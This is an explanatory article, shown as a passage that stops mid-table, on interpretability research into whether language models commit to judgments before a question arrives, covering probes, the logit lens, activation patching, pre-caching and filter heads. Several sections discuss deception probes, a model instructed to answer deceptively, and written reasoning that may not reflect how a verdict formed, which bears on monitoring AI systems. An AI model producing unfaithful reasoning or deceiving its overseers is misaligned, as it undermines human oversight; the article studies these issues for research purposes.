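# When language models commit to judgments before they know what will be asked

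## How a language model reads, and how its unspoken judgments are measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the end and repeating the calculation. It reads from the first word to the last, and at each word it computes a long list of numbers that it keeps and uses for everything that follows. Some of those numbers may already represent a judgment about the text so far, such as that one option in a list is correct or that a web page contains a trick. *Early commitment* means a judgment that is present in the model, and affects its later output, before anyone asks for it or the model states it.

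Whether models form verdicts early matters in practice because people supervise them mostly by reading what they write. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer (a *chain of thought*). If a model formed its verdict while it was still reading its documents, the written reasoning is a poor record of where the verdict came from. Early verdicts would also be a reason to care about the order in which people supply documents and questions.

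A model could instead store only what an item is, and compare the item with the question once there is one. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, took names for the two strategies from computer programming. In *eager evaluation*, the model judges an item as it reads and stores the result at that item's place in the text. In *lazy evaluation*, it waits to test the item until an answer is due. In both cases, "judgment" means an internal quantity that varies with some evaluation that people can check from outside, such as right or wrong. It does not imply that the model has opinions or experience.

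### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Many researchers picture this process in the way that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, laid out. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Writing $x_t^{l}$ for the vector at token $t$ after layer $l$:

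$$x_t^{l} = x_t^{l-1} + \text{attention}_t^{l} + \text{feedforward}_t^{l}$$

The feed-forward part works on each token separately, while attention carries information from one token to another. Each layer adds to the stream, so whatever it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

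Attention resembles a search. From the residual stream at each token, an attention head (a layer has many) computes three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The head compares the query at the present token $t$ with the key at each token $i$, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i W_O$$

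Here $d$ is the length of the keys, and $W_O$ converts the result back to the format of the residual stream. For example, a head whose queries match the keys of negative adjectives would copy information from those adjectives to the current token.

Both sums stop at $t$. This restriction, called the *causal mask*, lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Programmers implement it by setting the match score for every later position to a very large negative number, in effect minus infinity, as described in *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how transformers solve logic problems. The softmax then gives those positions a weight of zero.

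### What later text cannot change

Suppose a model reads "The handle came loose in the second week" and then "Should I buy this kettle?" The vectors at the word "loose" depend only on the words up to and including "loose." If the user had asked for a translation instead, the vectors for the first sentence would have been the same. Software for running models therefore computes each token's keys and values once, stores them in a key-value cache, and reuses them when processing later tokens.

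Later text therefore cannot change what the model computed at an earlier token, only how the model uses it. The question's tokens produce their own queries, so a question about durability can put weight on different parts of a review than a question about delivery. To get vectors for the review that take the question into account, someone would have to paste the review again after the question.

A first impression isn't necessarily binding. The cache holds keys and values from every layer, so when the model processes a later token, it can draw on something close to a plain record of the earlier words from the lower layers and on its interpretation of them from the higher layers. It also does new computation at each later token. If the reviewer then writes "Correction: that was my old kettle", the vectors at "loose" keep their content, but the vectors at "old kettle" can hold information that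 leads the model to discount it. The mask guarantees that the record is permanent, but how far a verdict in that record constrains the eventual answer has to be determined by experiment.

### One review, three moments

A longer review might say that the kettle boils fast, the handle came loose, and the shop refunded the money without fuss. A person who reads it idly may form an opinion of the kettle even though nobody asked for one. A model might do something similar. If the model has a verdict after it reads the text but before anyone says what to do with the text, it formed that verdict *before the question*.

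Now the user asks whether this kettle would suit a busy office. The model has processed the question but has not started its reply. A verdict that appears at this point formed *before the answer*, and before any written reasoning that could have produced it.

The model then writes about the fast boiling, the handle and the refund, and after some lines concludes that the office should look elsewhere. If the "no" was already in place after the first line, it formed *during the reasoning*, before the model stated it.

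A model that answers an easy question in one word must have worked out that word by the time it writes it, so a verdict just before the answer is almost inevitable. A verdict before the question would be much more surprising, because the model would be using part of a limited vector for an evaluation that nobody may ever request.

Which case an experiment tests depends on the text before the measured token. If the user asks about the office first and then pastes the review, any verdict at the word "loose" forms with the question already known. Many multiple-choice experiments have this order. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave models a question followed by four options, so the signals they found at the end of each option formed after the question but before the answer. Some texts also make the question easy to predict. Most people who ask about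 a product review want to know whether the product is good, and a model that evaluates a review unasked may be responding to that question.

### Linear probes

The *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal vectors. They run the model on many texts with known labels, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and save the residual-stream vector $r$ at a chosen layer and token. Then they fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

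$$p = \sigma(w \cdot r + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The test uses texts that played no part in the fitting.

A language model's vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $w = (0.8, -0.6, 0.4)$ and $b = -1$. If the vector at the end of a favourable review is $r = (2, -1, 0.5)$, then $w \cdot r = 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.4$. Adding $b$ gives 1.4, so the score is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.80. If an unfavourable review has the vector $r = (0.5, 1, 0.5)$, then $w \cdot r = 0.4 - 0.6 + 0.2 = 0$. Adding $b$ gives $-1$, so the score is $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27.

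Researchers often summarise a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If three favourable reviews score 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and two unfavourable ones score 0.50 and 0.27, the favourable review scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Wong and colleagues preferred this measure to plain accuracy because three of the four options in each of their questions are wrong. A probe that labelled every option "wrong" would be right 75% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but a monitor in daily use does, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

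A probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes using single tokens of a model's written reasoning predicted its final answer at close to chance, while probes that pooled information across many tokens succeeded on the same task.

A probe's success can be hard to interpret. If most of the unfavourable reviews in the training set concern kettles and most of the favourable ones concern toasters, the probe could score very well by detecting the topic of the text. Its accuracy would then be no evidence about the model's evaluation.

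Real probes sometimes detect something other than what they were built to detect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that separate malicious requests from ordinary ones before the model replies. On a small Gemma model, they were about 99% accurate. When the experimenters removed the harmful content from the malicious prompts but kept their form, accuracy fell to between 8% and 25%, because the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words and still flagged the prompts. The evidence in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* is more mixed. Its probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed a baseline that used only the prompts' words on prompts built to defeat keyword matching, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) flagged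 many harmless pieces of fiction.

The remedy is to test probes on cases where the text and the model's view differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses datasets in which the true statement is the less likely one, one that a persona would deny, or one that goes against the instructions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts from multiple-choice questions to which a model gave the same letter ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that pushes it towards a different letter. Some responses follow the hint and others keep the original answer. The transcript alone isn't enough to distinguish them, so a probe that can do so must be using other information. The model has already answered by then, so this design checks probes but does not itself detect an early judgment. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, keeps the same probe and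 changes the input. A probe that reads the height of the object the robot should pick up should switch objects, without retraining, when the instruction changes from the red mug to the blue bowl.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) showed in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe meant to detect a model's final answer may instead pick up the word the model is about to write.

### The logit lens

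A probe needs labelled examples. The *logit lens* needs none, because it borrows the model's own final step. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last:

$$\text{lens}(x^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{l})\, W_U\big)$$

where "norm" is the model's standard rescaling of the vector. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain.

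This example uses the vector $(2, -1, 0.5)$ from the favourable review again, without the rescaling, and a vocabulary of three words. The columns of $W_U$ are $(1, -0.5, 0)$ for "good", $(-0.5, 1, 0)$ for "bad" and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ for "kettle". The logits are then 2.5, −2.0 and 1.5. The softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.73, 0.01 and 0.27, so "good" is the most probable word at this layer.

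That reading only suggests that the model has made a judgment. It is always predicting the next token, and in the middle of a review the next token might well be "good". A lens reading that favours an evaluative word is better evidence of a judgment at a point in the text where that word could not plausibly come next.

Blank readings are weak evidence too, because the method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is only approximately true. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the probability the lens gave the answer was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle of the network, and often increased sharply near the end. That curve may partly reflect the answer taking shape and partly the vectors shifting into a format that $W_U$ can decode. The *tuned lens* trains a small correction for each layer to reduce this problem. A later refinement,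 the *Jacobian lens* of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows which words a vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

### Forced answers

The simplest instrument requires no access to internal vectors at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it under the name "early answering":

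1. Let the model reason to the end and record its final answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off after no sentences, after one sentence, after two, and so on.
3. At each cut, prompt the model to answer at once.
4. Count how often the forced answer matches the final one.

If the model's answer after one sentence nearly always matches its answer after six, the last five sentences probably did little to determine the final answer. Boppana and colleagues refine the third step by applying a softmax to the logits of the four options. This gives a probability for each option, and so a measure of confidence, as well as the letter the model chooses.

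Forcing an answer with all the reasoning removed tests whether the model has a verdict before it answers, and cutting the reasoning off at later points tests whether it has one during the reasoning. A forced answer can't show a verdict before the question, because forcing an answer requires asking a question.

A forced answer shows what the model would reply if stopped at that point, but the model may not have settled on that answer beforehand. The prompt for an answer triggers new computation, which can use all the text so far, so the model may work out its reply only then. Cutting the reasoning short also puts the model in a situation it did not bring about itself, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that this lowers forced-answer accuracy in smaller models. A probe reads vectors from the undisturbed run, which avoids these problems, but it may detect something that only correlates with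 the verdict. When the two methods agree, each partly makes up for the other's weakness.

### Patching and steering

Probes and lenses observe. To find out whether a stored quantity does anything, an experimenter has to change it.

*Activation patching* replaces internal vectors in one run of a model with those from another. Suppose the model reads a favourable review and then the question "Would the writer buy it again?" The experimenter saves the vectors at the last word of the review. In a second run, the model reads an unfavourable review with the same question. The experimenter repeats the second run, but substitutes the saved vectors at the last word of the review and lets the model compute everything afterwards as usual. If the answer moves from "no" towards "yes", the saved vectors carried information that affects the answer.

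Wong and colleagues express the size of the shift as a fraction, using the logit $\ell$ of the answer from the first run:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

The "clean" run supplies the vectors and the "corrupt" run receives them. If the logit of "yes" is 6 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupt run and 5 after patching, the patch has restored three quarters of the difference.

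Replacing a whole vector transfers everything in it, topic and tone included. A narrower version transfers only the part that a probe reads. With $w$ scaled to length 1,

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupt}} + (w \cdot r_{\text{clean}} - w \cdot r_{\text{corrupt}})\, w$$

sets the probe's reading to its value in the clean run and leaves the rest of the vector alone. This ties the causal test to the quantity that the probe found, at the price of missing a judgment that spreads over several directions.

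*Steering* needs no second run. The experimenter picks a direction $u$, often a probe's $w$ or the difference between the average vectors of two groups of texts, and adds a dose of it while the model works:

$$x' = x + \alpha u$$

Ferrando and colleagues describe a case in which adding a negative multiple of a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. A related test removes a direction altogether. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that deleting the direction of the answer's token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model on one reasoning task, with the strongest effect in late layers. This limits what the result can support, because the model needs that direction in late layers to write the word, and deleting it there may disrupt the writing without changing any earlier judgment.

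If altering the vectors changes the output, the vectors can influence it. But the change may not reflect how the model normally works, because a large enough alteration gives the vectors values that no ordinary text would produce. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) guard against this by checking that the model still gives well-formed answers when its vectors are altered.

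When an intervention doesn't change the output, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network can compensate. Sharma and colleagues found that patching a single attention head often had too little effect to change the output because other heads counteracted it, so they had to patch a whole set at once. When Han and colleagues tried steering, it failed their own check on whether the method was working, so they did not use it as evidence against other researchers' causal findings.

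### Decodable, used, resistant to change

The instruments supply three levels of evidence about a judgment, from weakest to strongest. A judgment is *decodable* if a probe or lens can recover it from the model's vectors. It is *used* if changing it changes what the model later does. It is *resistant to change* if it still determines the answer despite good reasons to abandon it. In the kettle example, a probe at the last word of the review tests whether the judgment is decodable, patching that word and watching the recommendation tests whether it is used, and the reviewer's correction tests whether it is resistant to change. Early commitment, as defined at the outset, must shape the output, so the judgment must at least be used, which a probe alone can't establish.

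Showing that a judgment can be decoded from a model's activations is far from showing that the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues measured this gap in Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to a factual statement and examined the vector at the last token before its reply, so the judgment they studied formed before the answer. They split the vector into thousands of component features and ranked these in two ways, by how closely they align with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" output is to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

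The gap shrinks under a stricter test, in which the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. The effect was 12% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Probe-only features therefore have some effect on the output, but they are a poor guide to what drives it for anyone relying on a probe alone. Wong and colleagues found the same problem in multiple choice. A probe could read the winning option right after the last option, but patching its reading there had a negligible effect on the letter the model gave.

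Information can also be used without being easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the image that held the objects flipped the prediction, though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. A researcher who patched only where probes did well would have missed the middle layers' effect on the prediction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats readout and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

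Fewer experiments reach the top rung, resistance, and an answer can be stable without being resistant. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of a model's final answer through its written reasoning. They typically found a sharp transition from passing guesses to a confident answer, after which further steps left the probability unchanged. This shows that the answer was stable during the reasoning, but it doesn't establish resistance, because the later steps may have given the model no reason to reconsider.

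Lanham and colleagues came closer to testing resistance by planting an error in the model's reasoning. A second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, which was plausible in at least 80% of cases, and the original model continued from there to an answer. If the answer follows the mistake, the conclusion was not yet fixed. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have been committed to it or may have noticed the error and corrected it in later sentences. Sound evidence against the early verdict, like the reviewer's correction about the old kettle, provides a cleaner test. A model that reasons well should change its answer in response, so failing to do so counts as resistance.

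## Why training on the next word can produce features before they are needed

The way training adjusts a language model's weights explains a good part of eager evaluation, even though the training task doesn't seem to give the model a reason to form verdicts. Most of the training consists of predicting the next token of existing text. The *loss* at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In a kettle review, the token after "The handle came loose in the second" is "week", and whether anyone should buy the kettle has no bearing on it.

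### How a later word trains an earlier position

For each weight, training computes how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These numbers together are the *gradient*, and training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is summed over every position in the text, and the model uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the contributions by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient is

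$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{same position}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{cross-position}}$$

The first sum rewards the computation at a position for predicting its own next token, and the second rewards it for helping with later predictions. The causal mask rules out terms with $i > j$.

A cross-position term travels backwards along the attention connection that carried the information forwards. For a single attention step from token $j$ to an earlier token $i$, the chain rule gives

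$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial\,\text{output}_j}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{output}_j}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The middle factor contains the attention weight $a_{j,i}$, so a token tends to get a strong training signal from later tokens that attend to it strongly. If the kettle review ends with "I sent it back" and the model attends to "loose" when it predicts "back", the loss on "back" adjusts what the model computes at "loose".

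*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post from July 2023, had already made this argument in words. It predicted that models would give up some accuracy on easy tokens to prepare for harder ones. In its example, a model starts retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is". *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) restates the underlying point that a token's vector receives gradient from the losses on all later tokens.

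A text of 64 tokens has 64 same-position terms and 2,016 cross-position ones, but these counts are a poor guide to the terms' strength. Wu and colleagues measured both parts over the training of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, and found that the same-position part was consistently larger.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

There are two possible explanations when information at an early token helps predict later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes a feature because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. *Breadcrumbs* are features that the model computes to predict the next token and that also happen to help later. A feature that represents the reviewer's annoyance could be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict both the next few words and the closing recommendation.

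To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models without the cross-position sum, a method they call *myopic training*. A myopic model can still attend to everything it has read and learn to use earlier vectors at later tokens, but later losses don't shape those earlier vectors. Anything it gains from context must therefore come from breadcrumbs. The *myopia gap*, the amount by which its loss exceeds an ordinary model's, measures the value of pre-caching.

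They first built a task in which pre-caching ought to pay. At each step $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ has no use at step $n$ but may be useful at any of the next ten steps. A two-layer model has little capacity to compute ten sines at once when the switch comes on, so computing each one as its number arrives works better. Ordinary training produced this solution. Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ at step $n$ after the first layer, and the loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26.

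The setting most relevant to early judgments is $p = 0.01$, where the chance that none of the next ten steps needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, yet the model still computed the sines. Training can therefore produce a feature that usually goes unused, if it is useful when needed and hard to compute late.

Multiplication gave a similar result. The researchers padded the numbers with zeros, which gave the model extra tokens that carried no new information. With padding to ten digits, the ordinary model multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The myopic model was correct 39% of the time with padding to five digits and 5% with padding to ten. The ordinary model seems to have used the padding tokens for calculation, which myopic training doesn't reward.

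Ordinary text looked different. The researchers trained GPT-2, at 124 million weights, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Context lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provide about 94% of the benefit. The researchers also trained a new model only to predict the next token, while it read earlier context from the ordinary model's vectors. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so training that also served later tokens reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

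The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The 2023 forum post described the same trend in informal runs up to 1.5 billion, but gave no figures. The Pythia runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so they measure what a model loses when the cross-position signal stops. This may differ from what a model would fail to learn if it never had that signal. One possible objection is that myopic models need longer to train. The researchers reply in *Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'* (2024), a summary written with their help, that this would only inflate the gap, which makes the small gap in GPT-2 more convincing. On the sine task, the myopic model's loss stayed at its starting value throughout training.

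These old results on small models show that next-token training can produce pre-caching, and they suggest that pre-caching matters more as models grow. We can't tell from them how much a 2026 model pre-caches.

### Features that are no use for the next token

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, study single features rather than a model's overall loss. They pick a vector in the residual stream, at one token and one layer, and split the gradient into three parts by its route. The *direct* part passes through that vector to the prediction of the next token. The *pre-cached* part passes through the vector and then through attention to later predictions. The *shared* part does not pass through the vector. The shared part matters because every position uses the same weights. If the model learns to detect annoyance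 where that helps predict the next word, the same weights will also detect it at words where it doesn't help. A feature can therefore appear early as a side effect, even where training doesn't reward it, and this can happen under myopic training too.

To find out which part built a feature, the researchers train a small model and fit a linear probe $w$ for the feature. They then repeat the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step they compare the probe's reading with its reading in the finished model, whose weights are $\theta^*$:

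$$R = \tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_\theta - w\cdot r_{\theta^*}\big)^2, \qquad I(G) = \nabla_\theta R\cdot G$$

$R$ is the remaining mismatch and $G$ is one of the three parts of the gradient. A training step along $-G$ shrinks the mismatch in proportion to $I(G)$, so if $I(G)$ sums to a positive number over the whole run, this part helped build the feature.

They applied the method to a model that predicts legal moves in Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet the model represents them, though less accurately than the squares that matter. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part had no clear influence (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), but the pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) both helped. The figures come from one training run and varied a lot with the stage of the game.

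In tiny language models trained on children's stories, parts of speech and grammatical roles came mainly from the direct part, and probes read them about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far the story had progressed. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, an increase six times as large as in GPT-2, even though these models are far smaller. This difference may be partly because Rofin and colleagues also stop later losses from training the weights that produce earlier tokens' keys and values, which Wu and colleagues allow. The trend with size is therefore less consistent than the Pythia results alone suggest.

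Retraining a large model twice costs too much, so for Gemma 2, in its two-billion-parameter version, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They split the vectors at layer 15 into some 16,000 component features, removed one feature at a time at a token $i$ where it was active, and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

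If removing a feature shifts the next prediction by 0.02 and later ones by 0.08 in total, $Q$ is 4, and the feature mostly affects later predictions. The features with the highest and lowest $Q$ tended to involve code and other formal structure.

They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single vector. If pre-caching explained this ability, the map should rely on features with high $Q$, but it relied on them less than on the others. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, that one vector predicts several coming tokens largely because neighbouring predictions need similar information. However, $Q$ describes only the finished model and the surrounding region of weights, not how training got there. It also covers only the ten tokens after the feature, whereas a model may judge a document hundreds of tokens before a question about it arrives.

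### When a judgment helps prediction

None of these experiments looked for an evaluation such as "true" or "good". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that next-word training could produce one for truth because false statements tend to appear together, so a model that notices one can better predict what comes next. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. In a corpus of news articles with labels for whether each event happened, two events from the same article were both labelled as definitely not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance.

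They tested the idea on four-token sequences: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In a fraction $\rho$ of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Knowing whether the first pair is true lowers the ideal loss on the last token by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, when there are many possible attributes. At $\rho = 0.5$ that is a full bit, and at $\rho = 0.99$ only about 0.08. The small incentive was enough. A one-layer model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 its vectors began to separate true from false.

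Models with more layers stored the result in different places in different runs. In some runs, the model encoded the truth of the first pair at the first attribute and copied it forward, even though the next token is a random subject, which a truth value can't help predict. In others, the second subject attended directly to both tokens of the pair. The first strategy looks like eager evaluation and the second is closer to lazy evaluation, and the same training objective produced both.

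Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Meta's Llama-3-8B as it completed factual sentences. The correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the direction from "false" to "true" at one layer generally made the correct word more likely again. Nobody had asked whether the earlier sentences were true, so this is evidence that the model forms a judgment before any question and uses it. "True" here means little more than agreement with the usual claims in the training data.

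The same reasoning applies to other evaluations. A verdict on the kettle helps to predict the reviewer's tone in the next sentence, the star rating and any reply from the manufacturer. The verdict could arise as a breadcrumb, through pre-caching, or as a by-product of shared weights. The sine task shows that pre-caching is possible, and the Gemma result supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for short-range look-ahead, but neither shows how a model comes to evaluate a passage. Finding out would require training a myopic model and probing it for the verdict, or tracing the verdict's own gradients. All of these routes are much less likely to produce an evaluation that rarely affects the following text, such as whether a paragraph would answer some unusual question.

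### How post-training changes the incentive

After this first stage, developers train the model further to act as an assistant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form of instruction tuning, in which developers set the loss to zero on every token outside the assistant's reply. This removes the same-position term in the sum above from every token of the user's text except the last one before the reply. Training therefore no longer shapes the vectors at a pasted review to predict the review itself. It shapes them only through attention, based on how well the model predicts the reply, so it favors vectors that help with whatever the assistant will have to write.

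Changing a model's training objective does not necessarily create new mechanisms. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks. They counted the model as planning if an internal feature pointed to a later token, and suppressing that feature both changed the words leading up to the token and removed the token itself. The base model already planned, though less successfully, so instruction tuning had refined an existing ability. The study examined planning while writing, which may work differently from evaluation while reading. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also finds changes consistent with later training using existing mechanisms, but does not treat them as strong evidence.

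In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested more directly whether post-training changes what a model stores as it reads. The models read a German text and then judged whether a human or an AI had written it. Their answers were scored using $d'$, which is zero when the answers don't distinguish the two kinds of text and negative when they tend to get them backwards. On textbook summaries, the base version of the Apertus model scored 0.43, and the supervised fine-tuned version scored −0.04.

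Laubrock then patched vectors between the two versions at layer 16 of 32. Giving the tuned model the base model's vectors for the text left it near chance, at −0.11. Giving it the base model's vectors for the question after the text restored it to 0.41. So most of the change was in how the model used the text once the question arrived. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps the stored keys and values of base and fine-tuned models. According to Laubrock, it found that fine-tuned behaviour is carried mainly by the system prompt and the formatting tokens around the user's message.

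Between layers 2 and 12 of Apertus, the text's own vectors carried roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. In a second model, OLMo 2, they carried none at any layer. This was not a clean test of whether the models form a verdict before the question, because the instruction before the text had already named the two alternatives, "human" and "AI". When Laubrock moved the whole question in front of the text, swapping the text's vectors at layer 16 still changed $d'$ by at most 0.12.

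## Lists: marking items while reading, or searching them once the question arrives

Lists make early judgments easier to study because the experimenter controls both what the model has to look for and when the request appears. Suppose a prompt contains the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife" and the request "Find the fruit". If the request comes first, the model can check each item as it reads. If the request comes last, the model processes "Peach" before it has any information about which category the user wants, and the causal mask prevents it from revising what it stored at that position.

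Sharma and colleagues gave Llama-70B, an 80-layer model, some prompts with the question before the list and some with the question after it. The model picked the right item in 99.32% of 1,024 lists with either order, but the order changed how it found the answer.

### Question last: searching the list

When the question comes after the list, some attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the item that fits the request. They do this from the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Sharma and colleagues call them *filter heads*. A filter head's query at that token encodes the criterion, and its keys at the items encode what each item is.

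In a version with two numbers per vector, the first number stands for "fruit" and the second for "vehicle". The key at "Peach" is $(3, 0)$, the key at "Truck" is $(0, 3)$, and the other three keys are $(0, 0)$. A query for fruit, $(1, 0)$, scores 3 against "Peach" and 0 against everything else, so after the softmax "Peach" gets $e^3/(e^3+4)$, or about 83% of the attention. A query for vehicles, $(0, 1)$, gives the same share to "Truck". The keys are the same for both queries, and none of them marks an item as the answer.

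The researchers tested whether real queries work this way by moving them between prompts. In a source run, the model reads "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance" and a request for the fruit. In a destination run, it reads the list with the peach and the truck and a request for the vehicle. The researchers save the heads' queries at the end of the source run and substitute them in the destination run. If the queries carry the criterion, the answer should change from "Truck" to "Peach". "Peach" was not the right answer in either original run, so the substitution can't have just copied an answer across.

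To choose which heads to patch together, the researchers gave each head $h$ a switch $m_h$, which is 1 if they replace its query and 0 if they leave it alone:

$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{src}} + (1-m_h)\, q_h^{\text{dest}}$$

They then trained the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell(c_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \ne c_{\text{targ}}}\ell(c) + \lambda\sum_h m_h$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the logit of item $c$, $C$ is the destination list and $c_{\text{targ}}$ is the item that fits the source request, here the peach. The first two terms favour the peach over the other items. The last term charges a small price for every head, which keeps the set small. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the procedure selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total.

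The *causality* score is the share of test pairs in which the patched model ranks the target item above everything else on the list. The researchers selected the heads using types of object, so the other rows test whether the same heads also handle different criteria:

| Criterion | Causality |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
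| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 |

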